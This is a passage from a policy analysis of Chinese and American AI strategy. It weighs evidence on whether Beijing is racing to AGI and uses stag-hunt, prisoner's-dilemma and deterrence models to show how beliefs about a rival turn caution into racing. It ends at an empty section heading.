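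Xi was more explicit four months later in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI under human control at all times (Xi 2026, *Full text*). Arcesati writes in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, that this was his first known reference to loss of control of AI in particular. She is not sure that he shares Western researchers' worry about systems with the wrong goals. An essay published the day before the speech in the Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and power as they use AI.

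Chen's September article shows what *anquan* means to a security chief. The first of the six AI risks he listed was the threat to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. He was most worried about the Party's hold on power. Xi may be less worried about this. A translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session*, on a November 2025 Politburo meeting about internet control, concludes that Xi seemed to see AI as more of a help than a threat to the Party's control.

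An American who hears a Chinese official call for AI *anquan* would therefore do well to ask for an example.

### What the main texts say

| Text | On leading | On risk |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | Primary centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Jobs, privacy, social stability |
| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | "Win superiority" through research and Chinese chips and software | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
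| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | A Chinese role in writing international rules | "A widely recognized safety governance framework" |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | AI throughout the economy, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035 | AI as a tool for public safety, disaster response and law enforcement |
| Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | "Extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies | Risk management over the whole life of an AI system; effects on jobs |

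Xi's remarks at the Politburo's April 2025 study session on AI deserve the closest reading, because officials prepare these sessions for months and, as ChinaTalk explains, mostly use them to announce the leader's settled views. The Politburo had held only one earlier session on AI, in 2018. Xi told the Politburo to "face disparities head-on", admitting that China was behind in some areas. ChinaTalk's analyst found his comments on risk more specific than in 2018, but thought that only actions would show how serious he was.

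The Global AI Governance Action Plan came three months later and was aimed at a foreign audience. Geopolitechs (2025) reports that China released it at a conference in Shanghai where Premier Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. The organisation now exists, and in July 2026 Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, who wrote in the same forum as Arcesati, sees the new body as a counterweight to Western-led ones and a way to get developing countries to use Chinese AI. If she is right, China also competes through cooperation on AI.

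Officials choose their words for their audience. Xi spoke to the Politburo of winning superiority, while in Shanghai he said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". CnAISDA's name also varies with the audience. Singer and colleagues point out that "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

AI Plus, the State Council's policy of August 2025, mainly promotes the use of AI. Cowhig lists its six areas as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and describes it as an umbrella strategy with no single budget. Its applications range from farm machinery to care for the elderly. China could meet most of the policy's goals with models somewhat worse than America's best.

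The Five-Year Plan for 2026–30 keeps this emphasis on use and adds a push for better chips and models. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) notes that the plan combines faster breakthroughs with many provisions for smooth progress. A commentary in Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country with seven of the world's 28 best language models. But many researchers cited in MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) noticed a new confidence, and one recalled that five years earlier the aim had been not to fall too far behind the United States.

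### What Chinese company leaders want

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they are trying to build AGI. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) collects their statements. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024, "Our destination is AGI". Zhang Peng of Zhipu (Z.ai) said his company's original purpose was to find out what AGI is. Yang Zhilin named his company Moonshot after the same ambition. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, said in 2025 that AGI was certain and only a starting point for a superintelligence that could improve itself.

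Some of this is probably salesmanship. Zhang gave his interview shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public, and American executives have similar reasons to make big promises. Other Chinese business leaders are less interested. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, contrasts China's use of AI for practical problems with what he sees as an American search for answers to philosophical questions.

The Chinese executives who do want AGI often want to build a different kind of AI than American companies do. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes the typical American plan as automating programming and research so that AI builds better AI. Many Chinese scientists and executives instead want to start with a model that handles images and sound as well as language and can predict how its actions will affect its surroundings. They would then put it in a robot, let it act,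 and train it on the results. This cycle is much slower than one that runs entirely on computers, but it suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips, which may be part of its appeal.

Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to those of American ones. Singer and colleagues report that 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed commitments that an industry alliance drew up under the guidance of the industry ministry. Zhipu also signed the international commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit, under which developers set risk thresholds that would trigger precautions. Two other Chinese companies joined later. These promises do not limit how fast a company may develop AI.

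None of the heads of China's leading AI companies appears to have publicly answered Amodei's September call for a slowdown. They had little reason to welcome it, since he also wanted to keep advanced chips from reaching them. Days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. Commenting on a foreign proposal before the government had settled its position would also have been risky.

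At the annual meetings of China's legislature and its advisory body in March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control as it gained superhuman abilities. He proposed using more AI in cyber defence, which his company sells.

### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Chan argues that the government does not share the founders' ambition, and he suggests three reasons. Officials are unsure that today's methods will lead to AGI, and their plans set dates for adopting AI but none for a sudden leap in its abilities. They don't expect the first country to reach AGI to win everything, because China has often caught up quickly once someone else has shown that a technology works. And they treat AI like electricity or the internet, as a technology that improves many industries and no country "wins". The Wire China's *China isn't racing to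 artificial general intelligence* (2025) took the same view.

If Chinese leaders believe they can always catch up, being second for a while would worry them less than it worries many people in Washington. They would then have less reason to rush AI development, but also less reason to make concessions for a deal that stops America from rushing.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues the opposing case: the Chinese government pursues frontier research and everyday use together, so evidence of one is not evidence against the other. The Beijing city government and the science ministry have backed an institute devoted to general AI since 2020. The city adopted measures to promote general AI in 2023, and Shanghai started its own programme in April 2025, the same month Xi urged the Politburo to win superiority in AI.

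Part of the dispute is about translation. *Tongyong rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for AGI, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The 2017 plan uses the term once, in a list of research topics. Chan considers this a passing mention, while CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* says the plan treats general AI as "a key to dominating world AI". Chan also quotes a 2023 article in the *People's Daily* as evidence that officials mean something milder than AGI. But that article describes a "strong AI" that generalises as a person does, which is close to the American idea of AGI.

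The Five-Year Plan appeared a month after Chan's essay and weakened his argument based on official language. The plan tells researchers to "explore pathways" towards *tongyong rengong zhineng* and treats general-purpose large models separately, so Qian thinks it is no longer safe to assume the term means only general-purpose AI, though she calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". AI Safety in China is more cautious about the translation, and notes that "exploring pathways" implies no date and no confidence in any one method.

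The Jamestown analysis counts too much as AGI. It describes AI Plus as making "applied AGI" a national benchmark because the policy promotes AI agents and large models. By that standard, almost any government that supports modern AI is seeking AGI.

### Money, robots and weapons

The evidence from state spending is also inconclusive. China launched a national AI fund of $8.4 billion in January 2025, according to a radio station's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report (WMAL, 2025). Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending announced by four American companies for 2026 at $650 billion. This comparison is unfair to China because it sets one state fund against the budgets of large private firms, but it still suggests that Beijing was not using state spending to take the lead.

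Both sides can also cite the same spending as evidence. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) argue in *China's Embodied AI* that China supports AI in robots and vehicles both for profit and as a path to AGI. Qian thinks officials want robots mainly because the workforce is shrinking. According to The Washington Times (2025), Hannas estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of Chinese state spending on AGI may go to approaches other than large language models, but he said nobody knows the exact amounts. If these approaches matter as much as he believes, an outsider who watches only for giant data centres could miss a serious Chinese effort to build AGI.

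The evidence on military AI is clearer. Janes reports that the new Five-Year Plan gives priority to what the Chinese armed forces call "intelligentised" warfare, with more AI and unmanned systems. Chen wrote that whichever state uses algorithms to find and identify targets more accurately can take the initiative in battle, according to *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026). This is good evidence that China wants to be ahead in military AI, but weak evidence of a race to AGI, because software that finds targets does not need to match people across most intellectual work.

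### What would settle the dispute

According to Chan, a government sprinting towards AGI would import every advanced chip it could get, gather computing power under central control, and stop its companies from giving away their best models. By early 2026 Beijing had done none of these. It limited imports of Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale, to protect Chinese chipmakers. It had not taken over the data centres of Alibaba or Tencent. In July 2026 Xi again encouraged open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and adapt.

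These are good tests for a sprint, but they could easily miss a long race. A government that expected the contest to last 15 years might also protect its own chip industry first and use free models to win customers and programmers while it caught up. Better evidence of a long race would be an official target date for AGI, a large budget reserved for it, or orders to companies to use scarce chips for research instead of serving paying customers.

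Qian recommends paying more attention to what Chinese laboratories can do than to what they call it. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported in 2025 that its system had found more than 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. American researchers would recognise both as steps towards AI that improves itself, but neither organisation described its work that way. Automated programming is also profitable, however, so even a company that has never thought about AGI would want it.

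On the evidence up to late 2026, Chan is probably right that the leadership is not racing to build AGI, and the Jamestown analysis is right that AGI has moved up the official agenda. The leadership's restraint may matter less than it seems, because several Chinese companies want to build AGI, and the state encourages them and provides customers. China could therefore come close to building it without the Politburo ever deciding to race.

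### Signs of concern about extreme risk

CnAISDA is the most concrete sign that people near the Chinese government take catastrophic risks seriously. It launched in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. It is a network of existing bodies centred on Tsinghua University, and its leading figures include Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who have both signed international warnings. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, announced it and said it had government support, but outsiders don't know exactly what that support is.

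A document handed out at the launch called for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version also refers to existential risks, so the phrase was not meant only for foreigners. But the Chinese version is slightly weaker because it mentions early warning without thresholds.

CnAISDA has done less than its British counterpart. Singer and colleagues found no sign in mid-2025 that it had its own staff or budget, while the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did, and its website was only in English. The researchers concluded that the government probably backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. They also thought that its scientists were genuinely worried and might have influenced the Politburo's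 new language on risk.

MIRI compiled its April 2026 collection to show that China wants to coordinate on AI. The statements by officials include a January 2025 warning by Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang that "reckless competition among countries" would create an obvious danger that everyone ignored. In 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

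MIRI's campaign against superintelligence is easier to defend if China seems willing to cooperate. The quotations can be accurate and still give a one-sided picture. For example, the collection has nothing about winning superiority, although Xi used those words a year before it came out. Its most alarming statements also come from scientists such as Zeng Yi, while the officials it quotes talk about control, competition and rules, and none mentions extinction.

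In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI *anquan*. MIRI quotes *The Economist*'s view that this was Xi's clearest signal yet that he took the pessimists seriously. But Singer and colleagues found that the official explanation of the decision referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. They also found a later *People's Daily* article in which a provincial official called for research on "frontier safety technology". The decision gave some officials room to work on extreme risks, but those risks may not have been the reason for it.

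### Is the talk cheap?

A sceptic would say that China loses nothing by warning about AI, because it is in second place and limits on the most advanced systems would hold back the leader first. The warnings also give China a reputation for responsibility among the developing countries to which it hopes to sell AI.

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum as Arcesati, says Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models were far behind, and began to give it more attention as the models approached the frontier. That counts against the simplest version of the objection, under which officials should have lost interest as their companies caught up. But Lu also notes that a country near the frontier has more to gain from reassuring foreign customers, and she leaves open whether the change is sincere.

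Xi's April 2025 remarks and the Five-Year Plan were instructions to Chinese officials, who have to act on them. A leader who only wanted to impress foreigners would not need to put risk monitoring into a domestic plan. However, the monitoring may be for deepfakes and political rumours.

How much China has given up to reduce extreme AI risks is better evidence of its priorities than its leaders' statements. Its companies must register algorithms and pass security assessments, which takes time and money, but Lu describes the requirements on the underlying models as modest. There seems to be no public report of Beijing delaying a powerful model because people might lose control of it. Trump's White House accord with AI companies also has no legal force, so neither government has yet given up much to reduce extreme risks.

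### Beijing's answer to the slowdown

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 gave Beijing a chance to say whether it would slow down. *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, reports that the state-run newspaper *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Two days after the essay appeared, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together.

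Guo rejected Amodei's proposal without saying whether China would accept a different one. A government could have objected to the essay's chip restrictions and its warning about a Chinese lead whether it wanted a joint slowdown or had no intention of slowing. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described Beijing's difficulty by asking what the cooperation would consist of if America wants China's help with safety while denying it computing power.

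Chen's article, posted the day after the essay, did not mention the American calls for a slowdown, according to The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*. He warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to impose technology controls and "monopolise" industry standards. He named two American models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, as signs of a leap in cyber capabilities, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. A minister who sees American AI as a threat might favour limits on it, but he has a strong reason to want Chinese AI that can defend against it.

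Restrictions on China's own models would be better evidence of its aims than a spokesman's reply to Amodei. In July 2026 Arcesati mentioned media reports that China might limit access to its open-source models. She said it was unclear whether the discussion of export controls came from worry about AI with the wrong goals or from a wish to stop know-how leaking abroad.

Such limits would have a drawback, because free models have won Chinese companies users around the world, as Brookings describes. Schaefer, in the same forum as Arcesati, thinks Xi is not ready to give up open source. But she points out that releasing these models becomes riskier as they grow more powerful, and she expects more testing beforehand and stricter rules on what companies may release.

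How officials applied any such limits would help to show whether their motive was safety or winning the AI race. Beijing would be giving up customers and influence for safety if it held back models that failed tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control, but it would be using the limits to compete if it considered only whether a release would help foreign rivals.

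## How beliefs about the rival turn caution into racing

Many people who fear AI still want their country to race, because they expect the rival to build it whatever their own country does. Most respondents to CBS News' September poll wanted slower development and also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah quoted by the Los Angeles Times, rejects the reasoning that "they're doing it, so we have to do it." But that reasoning is sometimes sound, and a small example shows when.

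### Two countries, two choices

Suppose two countries each decide whether to hold back on advanced AI or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, on an arbitrary scale. The other country's payoffs mirror these.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best when both hold back. A country that races alone scores 3, because it gains a lead but runs a greater risk of disaster. If both race, they face the danger without gaining much of a lead. A country that holds back while the other races gets the worst result.

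Let *p* be the chance that the rival holds back. The average payoffs are then:

Holding back: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*

Racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Holding back is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, that is, when *p* is above two-thirds. Someone who puts the chance at 70 per cent should hold back, which averages 2.8 against 2.7 for racing. Someone who puts it at 60 per cent should race, which averages 2.6 against 2.4 for holding back. These two people fear AI equally and want the same outcome, but they take opposite sides in the debate because their expectations of the rival differ slightly.

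Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used the story to explain how states that want the same thing can fail to get it. A hunter who would rather have the stag will still chase the rabbit if he thinks someone else is about to. If he voices his suspicion, the others will expect him to leave and have more reason to leave themselves.

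Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner would gain lasting power over the loser. The average payoff from racing becomes 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than 4*p* because *p* cannot exceed 1. Trust alone can't prevent a race in this situation, known as the *prisoner's dilemma*, because even a country certain of its rival's restraint would get 5 by racing and only 4 by holding back. The rival would reason in the same way, so both would race and get 2 when they could have had 4.

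### What fear does to the numbers

Fear of AI leads people to favour racing only if they also believe that falling behind the rival would be worse than a race. If people come to think a race is more dangerous, so that the outcome in which both sides race is worth 1 instead of 2, the chance of the rival holding back needed to justify doing the same in the stag hunt falls from two-thirds to one-half. Someone who expects superintelligence to escape the control of whoever builds it would score any outcome in which someone races at 0, and would never do better by racing. Casar and Sanders, who want to outlaw superintelligence, hold roughly this position.

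Jervis thought the fear of being exploited, the 0 in the table, drove states apart more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated has time to see what the other side does before responding. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe "all but certain". In the example, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 1 also lowers the necessary chance to one-half. Amodei's plan to lengthen the American lead and then use some of it for safety follows the same logic.

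*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race and includes hostility between the teams as a parameter. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the chance that its AI works without disaster equals its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 minus its *enmity*, so a team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

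The next table applies their formulas to a case where the largest possible capability gap equals the advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution.

| Competitors | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% |

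In the model, halving the enmity between two teams that know nothing about capabilities removes the risk entirely, even though neither team gets better at making AI safe. Knowing the other teams' capabilities raises the risk, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. The percentages are not forecasts, since the model assumes one race with one winner, but they show how much of the danger can come from what competitors think of each other.

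### Trust or temptation

Much of the dispute over racing is about whether the two countries are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too, so people who see the race this way recommend talks, shared definitions and inspections. Those who see a prisoner's dilemma expect a country to cheat even when it trusts its rival to hold back, so they look for ways to punish cheating or remove its benefits.

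Xiao Qian leans towards the first view in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025), describing the rivalry as having many features of a security dilemma and locating its root in uncertainty about intentions. Jervis illustrates the dilemma with the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed it to keep shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also cut Germany off from its colonies. AI that finds flaws in software can likewise serve both defence and attack, because whoever can repair the flaws can also exploit them.

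Qi Haotian's essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues gives a reason to expect a prisoner's dilemma instead. AI could help the stronger side find the other's nuclear forces, and destroying them before they could retaliate would then be "both a possibility and a temptation". That would raise the payoff for racing alone well above 4.

The American version of this temptation is the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Biden's advisers came to believe that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance. This belief makes racing alone more rewarding. It also removes a possible way out of the prisoner's dilemma, which Jervis notes is easier to solve if the players expect to meet repeatedly. A country that cheats on one generation of AI models might face retaliation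 in the next, but not if cheating once gives it lasting dominance.

A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, rejects the picture of a race, arguing that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy and distil each other's knowledge. If so, a lead is worth less than it seems, and the two countries' situation is closer to a stag hunt. But such copying also makes restraint less rewarding, since a country that holds back can later catch up easily with one that doesn't, and a third country could use what either discovers.

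The United States and China may face a stag hunt on some AI issues and a prisoner's dilemma on others. Neither government would gain from an AI system that nobody can control, so loss of control is plausibly a stag hunt. Military AI looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, because better targeting can give one side an advantage over the other. An agreement limited to loss of control would avoid the harder problem of military AI only if a model's dangerous abilities can be separated from its militarily useful ones, and many abilities are both.

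### What Americans believe about China

In a May 2026 poll by NPR, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos, almost 8 in 10 Americans said China wanted to be the dominant world leader (OPB, *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs*, 2026). This fits the earlier finding that 74 per cent did not trust the Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI.

But Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is false. China already has rules in force, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke pointed out in The Wire China that it has been preparing a national AI law since mid-2023. State media have also carried warnings about superintelligence, such as Zeng Yi's in China Daily.

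A better-informed pessimist could accept all this and still expect China not to stop, since it could regulate chatbots strictly while racing to build better ones. The belief that China would refuse a mutual slowdown is untested, because Washington has not offered one.

### What China believes about America

Xiao writes that China sees American export controls as an attempt to contain its AI industry, preserve American hegemony and deny China its legitimate right to technological progress. The record of the Biden years largely supports the claim about containment. Transformer describes the October 2022 controls as part of a containment strategy, and quotes Axios reporting that Biden's moves were "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

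US policy is less consistent under Trump. His administration has allowed sales of some advanced chips to China, and Sacks argued that the United States was better off with Chinese AI running on American chips than on Chinese ones. This approach also aims for American leadership, but by selling chips to China rather than withholding them.

Chip controls create a security dilemma. American officials can sincerely regard them as protection, and the controls could in principle make American restraint more likely, because a longer lead makes it less dangerous for the United States to hold back. But they also convince Beijing that Washington is trying to win, which gives Beijing less reason to expect American restraint.

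The belief that talk of safety is a trick has weaker support. Amodei combines warnings about AI with calls for chip controls. His 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", as Transformer summarises it, described democracies racing ahead together and offering authoritarian states a choice between becoming liberal democracies and sharing the benefits, or facing a superior AI-enhanced military. A Chinese official could reasonably find that threatening. Yet much American safety advocacy targets American companies. People in each country suspect that calls for caution serve the other. In the United States, conservatives criticised Sanders for associating with Chinese officials when he discussed existential risk with Xue Lan and Zeng Yi on Capitol Hill in April 2026. Doug Kelly, head of the Meta-funded advocacy group American Edge Project, claimed that Chinese propaganda was trying to persuade Americans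 to stop building data centres.

Chinese technology media seem less suspicious than the government. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) analysed 61 Chinese articles and posts about four Western essays on advanced AI. It found that 85 per cent took no position on the essays, and most engaged with them seriously and sympathetically. One popular account called Amodei "gentle and elegant".

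But only 43 per cent mentioned US–China competition, which was central to all four essays. One financial outlet translated nearly all of an essay by Amodei but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. Duff thinks editors probably made such cuts themselves, partly out of caution and partly because their readers cared more about the technology. The cuts may make the warnings about AI easier to accept, but they also leave readers with little idea of why Americans would hesitate to trust China with AI.

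American talk of winning can weaken people in China who favour restraint. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Trump's Action Plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for guardrails. Changes of government add to the problem, because even a Chinese official who trusted one president's promise would have to guess what the next would do. Jervis observes that leaders cannot bind their successors, and Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

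### Who is racing whom

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it. In their account, most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and the government wanted AI mainly for economic development. American companies nevertheless cited China when they asked for more energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and the removal of state regulations.

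Transformer traces this practice back to at least 2017, when OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a campaign site paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. In its comments on Trump's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal.

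The article is not independent support for Ó hÉigeartaigh's view, because its author is writing a paper with him. But some of the history it recounts complicates the idea that companies invented the race. Several people behind Biden's chip controls came from circles that worried about AI. Jason Matheny, for example, had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because its pace alarmed them, and Amodei became a leading advocate of keeping China behind. These people had reasons to fear AI before they had anything to sell, and they supported racing because they feared a Chinese lead more.

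A company's motive also doesn't show that its warning is false, since oil companies might exaggerate a shortage during a real one. The stronger defence of the race narrative is that China could reach AGI soon after the United States without aiming for it. Sacks said that DeepSeek's R1 model, released on the day Trump returned to office, showed how competitive the race was. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want AGI. The 2026 Five-Year Plan also mentions it, which Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke could not have known when they wrote in 2025. If Chinese models are 6 to 12 months behind, China could take the lead during a long American slowdown even if its government had never planned to win.

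Still, each leading American company's nearest competitor is another American company. According to Transformer, Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion. If OpenAI alone paused, it would lose customers to Anthropic or Google within weeks, and to a Chinese company only later. The critique is therefore convincing about what drives the companies from month to month, but less so about what would happen if they all stopped for a year.

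If most of the pressure to race is domestic, Congress could relieve much of it without waiting for Beijing. Only a delay longer than the American lead would need China's cooperation, whether or not China is racing now. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that the race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy also follows from the stag hunt. Telling each side that the other will never stop makes it think restraint is less likely, and once it puts the chance below two-thirds, racing becomes the sensible choice.

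### Threatening the racer

Another approach is to ensure that no state gains by racing alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. The threat of sabotage should deter each state from trying. Dan Hendrycks directs an AI safety organisation, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the AI company Scale AI. Weeks earlier, Wang had published a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the AI war.

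In the example, suppose the threat of sabotage cuts the payoff for racing alone from 5 to 1. Racing is then worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*, and holding back is better if *p* exceeds 40 per cent. The threat has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in which a country needs much less trust in its rival to hold back. It should also make holding back alone less dangerous, because the country could still stop its rival.

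*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that deterrence fails if neither side can tell how far the other has got, and that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than the deterrence proposal assumes. A state may act too late if it underestimates its rival's progress, or attack an ordinary research project if it overestimates it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours cooperation, accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down, but warns that it could lead to military escalation, especially if AI projects became so well protected against sabotage that only missiles could stop them.

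Hendrycks and a co-author answer critics in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its AI lead into an insurmountable advantage, so the urge to sabotage will exist with or without a doctrine. They think agreed stabilising measures could turn that urge into a steadier form of deterrence. This is a fair reply to people who blame the proposal for creating the danger. But it doesn't solve the problem of observing a rival's progress, and it assumes that both governments will see a superintelligence project as a threat to their survival.

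*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate by the Washington think tank IAPS, starts its reconstruction of the argument for mutual deterrence with what China would expect. If Chinese leaders think, as Chan suggests, that they can catch up after someone else reaches AGI, they would have little reason to risk a war to prevent it. An American threat to attack Chinese projects could still deter China, but the deterrence would no longer be mutual.

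*Superintelligence Strategy* has drawn little public response in China. Duff found only six Chinese articles on it, compared with more than 20 each on Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" and the forecast "AI 2027". The only state-affiliated body he found discussing it was a state-backed think tank. Duff suggests that US–China deterrence is a more sensitive topic than AI's potential to transform society, and that it interests Chinese technology readers less. Chinese military planners may have studied the proposal in private, but there is little public sign that China accepts the doctrine. A deterrent is easy to misread in a crisis if only one side has agreed to discuss it.

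### Would people support an agreement?

Debates about racing often leave out the possibility that both sides hold back. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum from 1903 on whether to build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built one, if only Russia did and if both did, but omitted the case in which neither did, and it recommended building. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises the same mistake in a dialogue. A supporter of a pause proposes that America and China agree on conditions for starting and ending a joint one, and an opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses alone.

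Most American polls also ask about American caution without saying what China would do. Swartz reported that voters told Change Research they would accept stricter rules even at the risk of ceding the lead. These voters seem not to think holding back alone would be a catastrophe. Nobody knows how many more voters would accept stricter rules if China accepted them too.

The closest evidence on a binding agreement comes from a survey by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, which gave Americans arguments for and against an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons. Between 60 and 64 per cent found each of the opposing arguments convincing, including that limits on the United States and its allies could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. Between 74 and 81 per cent said the same of the supporting arguments, such as the risk of weapons getting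 out of control. After considering both sides, 74 per cent wanted the United States to work for a treaty with an international agency to enforce it, with no significant difference between the parties.

This result is useful because people had heard the argument about enemies before they decided. Many must have found it convincing and supported the treaty anyway. But the proposed treaty included an enforcement agency, and CISSM did not test how much support would fall without one. The treaty would also have included countries other than the United States and China, and banning one class of weapon would cost an economy far less than limiting advanced AI.

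Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey also asked Americans how likely the two countries were to cooperate on problems in governing AI. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that they saw potential for cooperation on some of these problems. The answers measure *p*, the expected chance of cooperation, but they are eight years old and do not show whether a higher *p* would have made anyone more willing to slow down.

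Distrust of America can't fully explain Chinese reluctance either. In the survey published by the Jamestown Foundation, Tsinghua and Peking University students were divided over the pause even though it would have bound American companies too. Some opponents probably wanted the benefits of AI sooner, and would have opposed a pause even if they fully trusted America to comply.

No published poll or experiment seems to have varied what respondents are told about whether the other country would comply with an AI agreement or whether inspectors could catch it cheating. Telling randomly chosen groups that the chance of compliance was 30, 60 or 90 per cent would show how much trust people need before they support their own country holding back.

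How inspections work would matter as much as the stated chance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have the United States and China each check compliance independently, using satellites, intercepted signals, declarations and inspections, so that neither had to take the other's word. It borrows language from Cold War arms treaties, under which each side agreed not to interfere with the other's monitoring, and adds protection and asylum for whistleblowers.

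Inspections could also do harm if they revealed too much. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more risks when they know how close their rivals are. If inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to a limit, American restraint would be safer, but also reporting that China was three weeks behind could restart the race.

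## What the two governments have agreed

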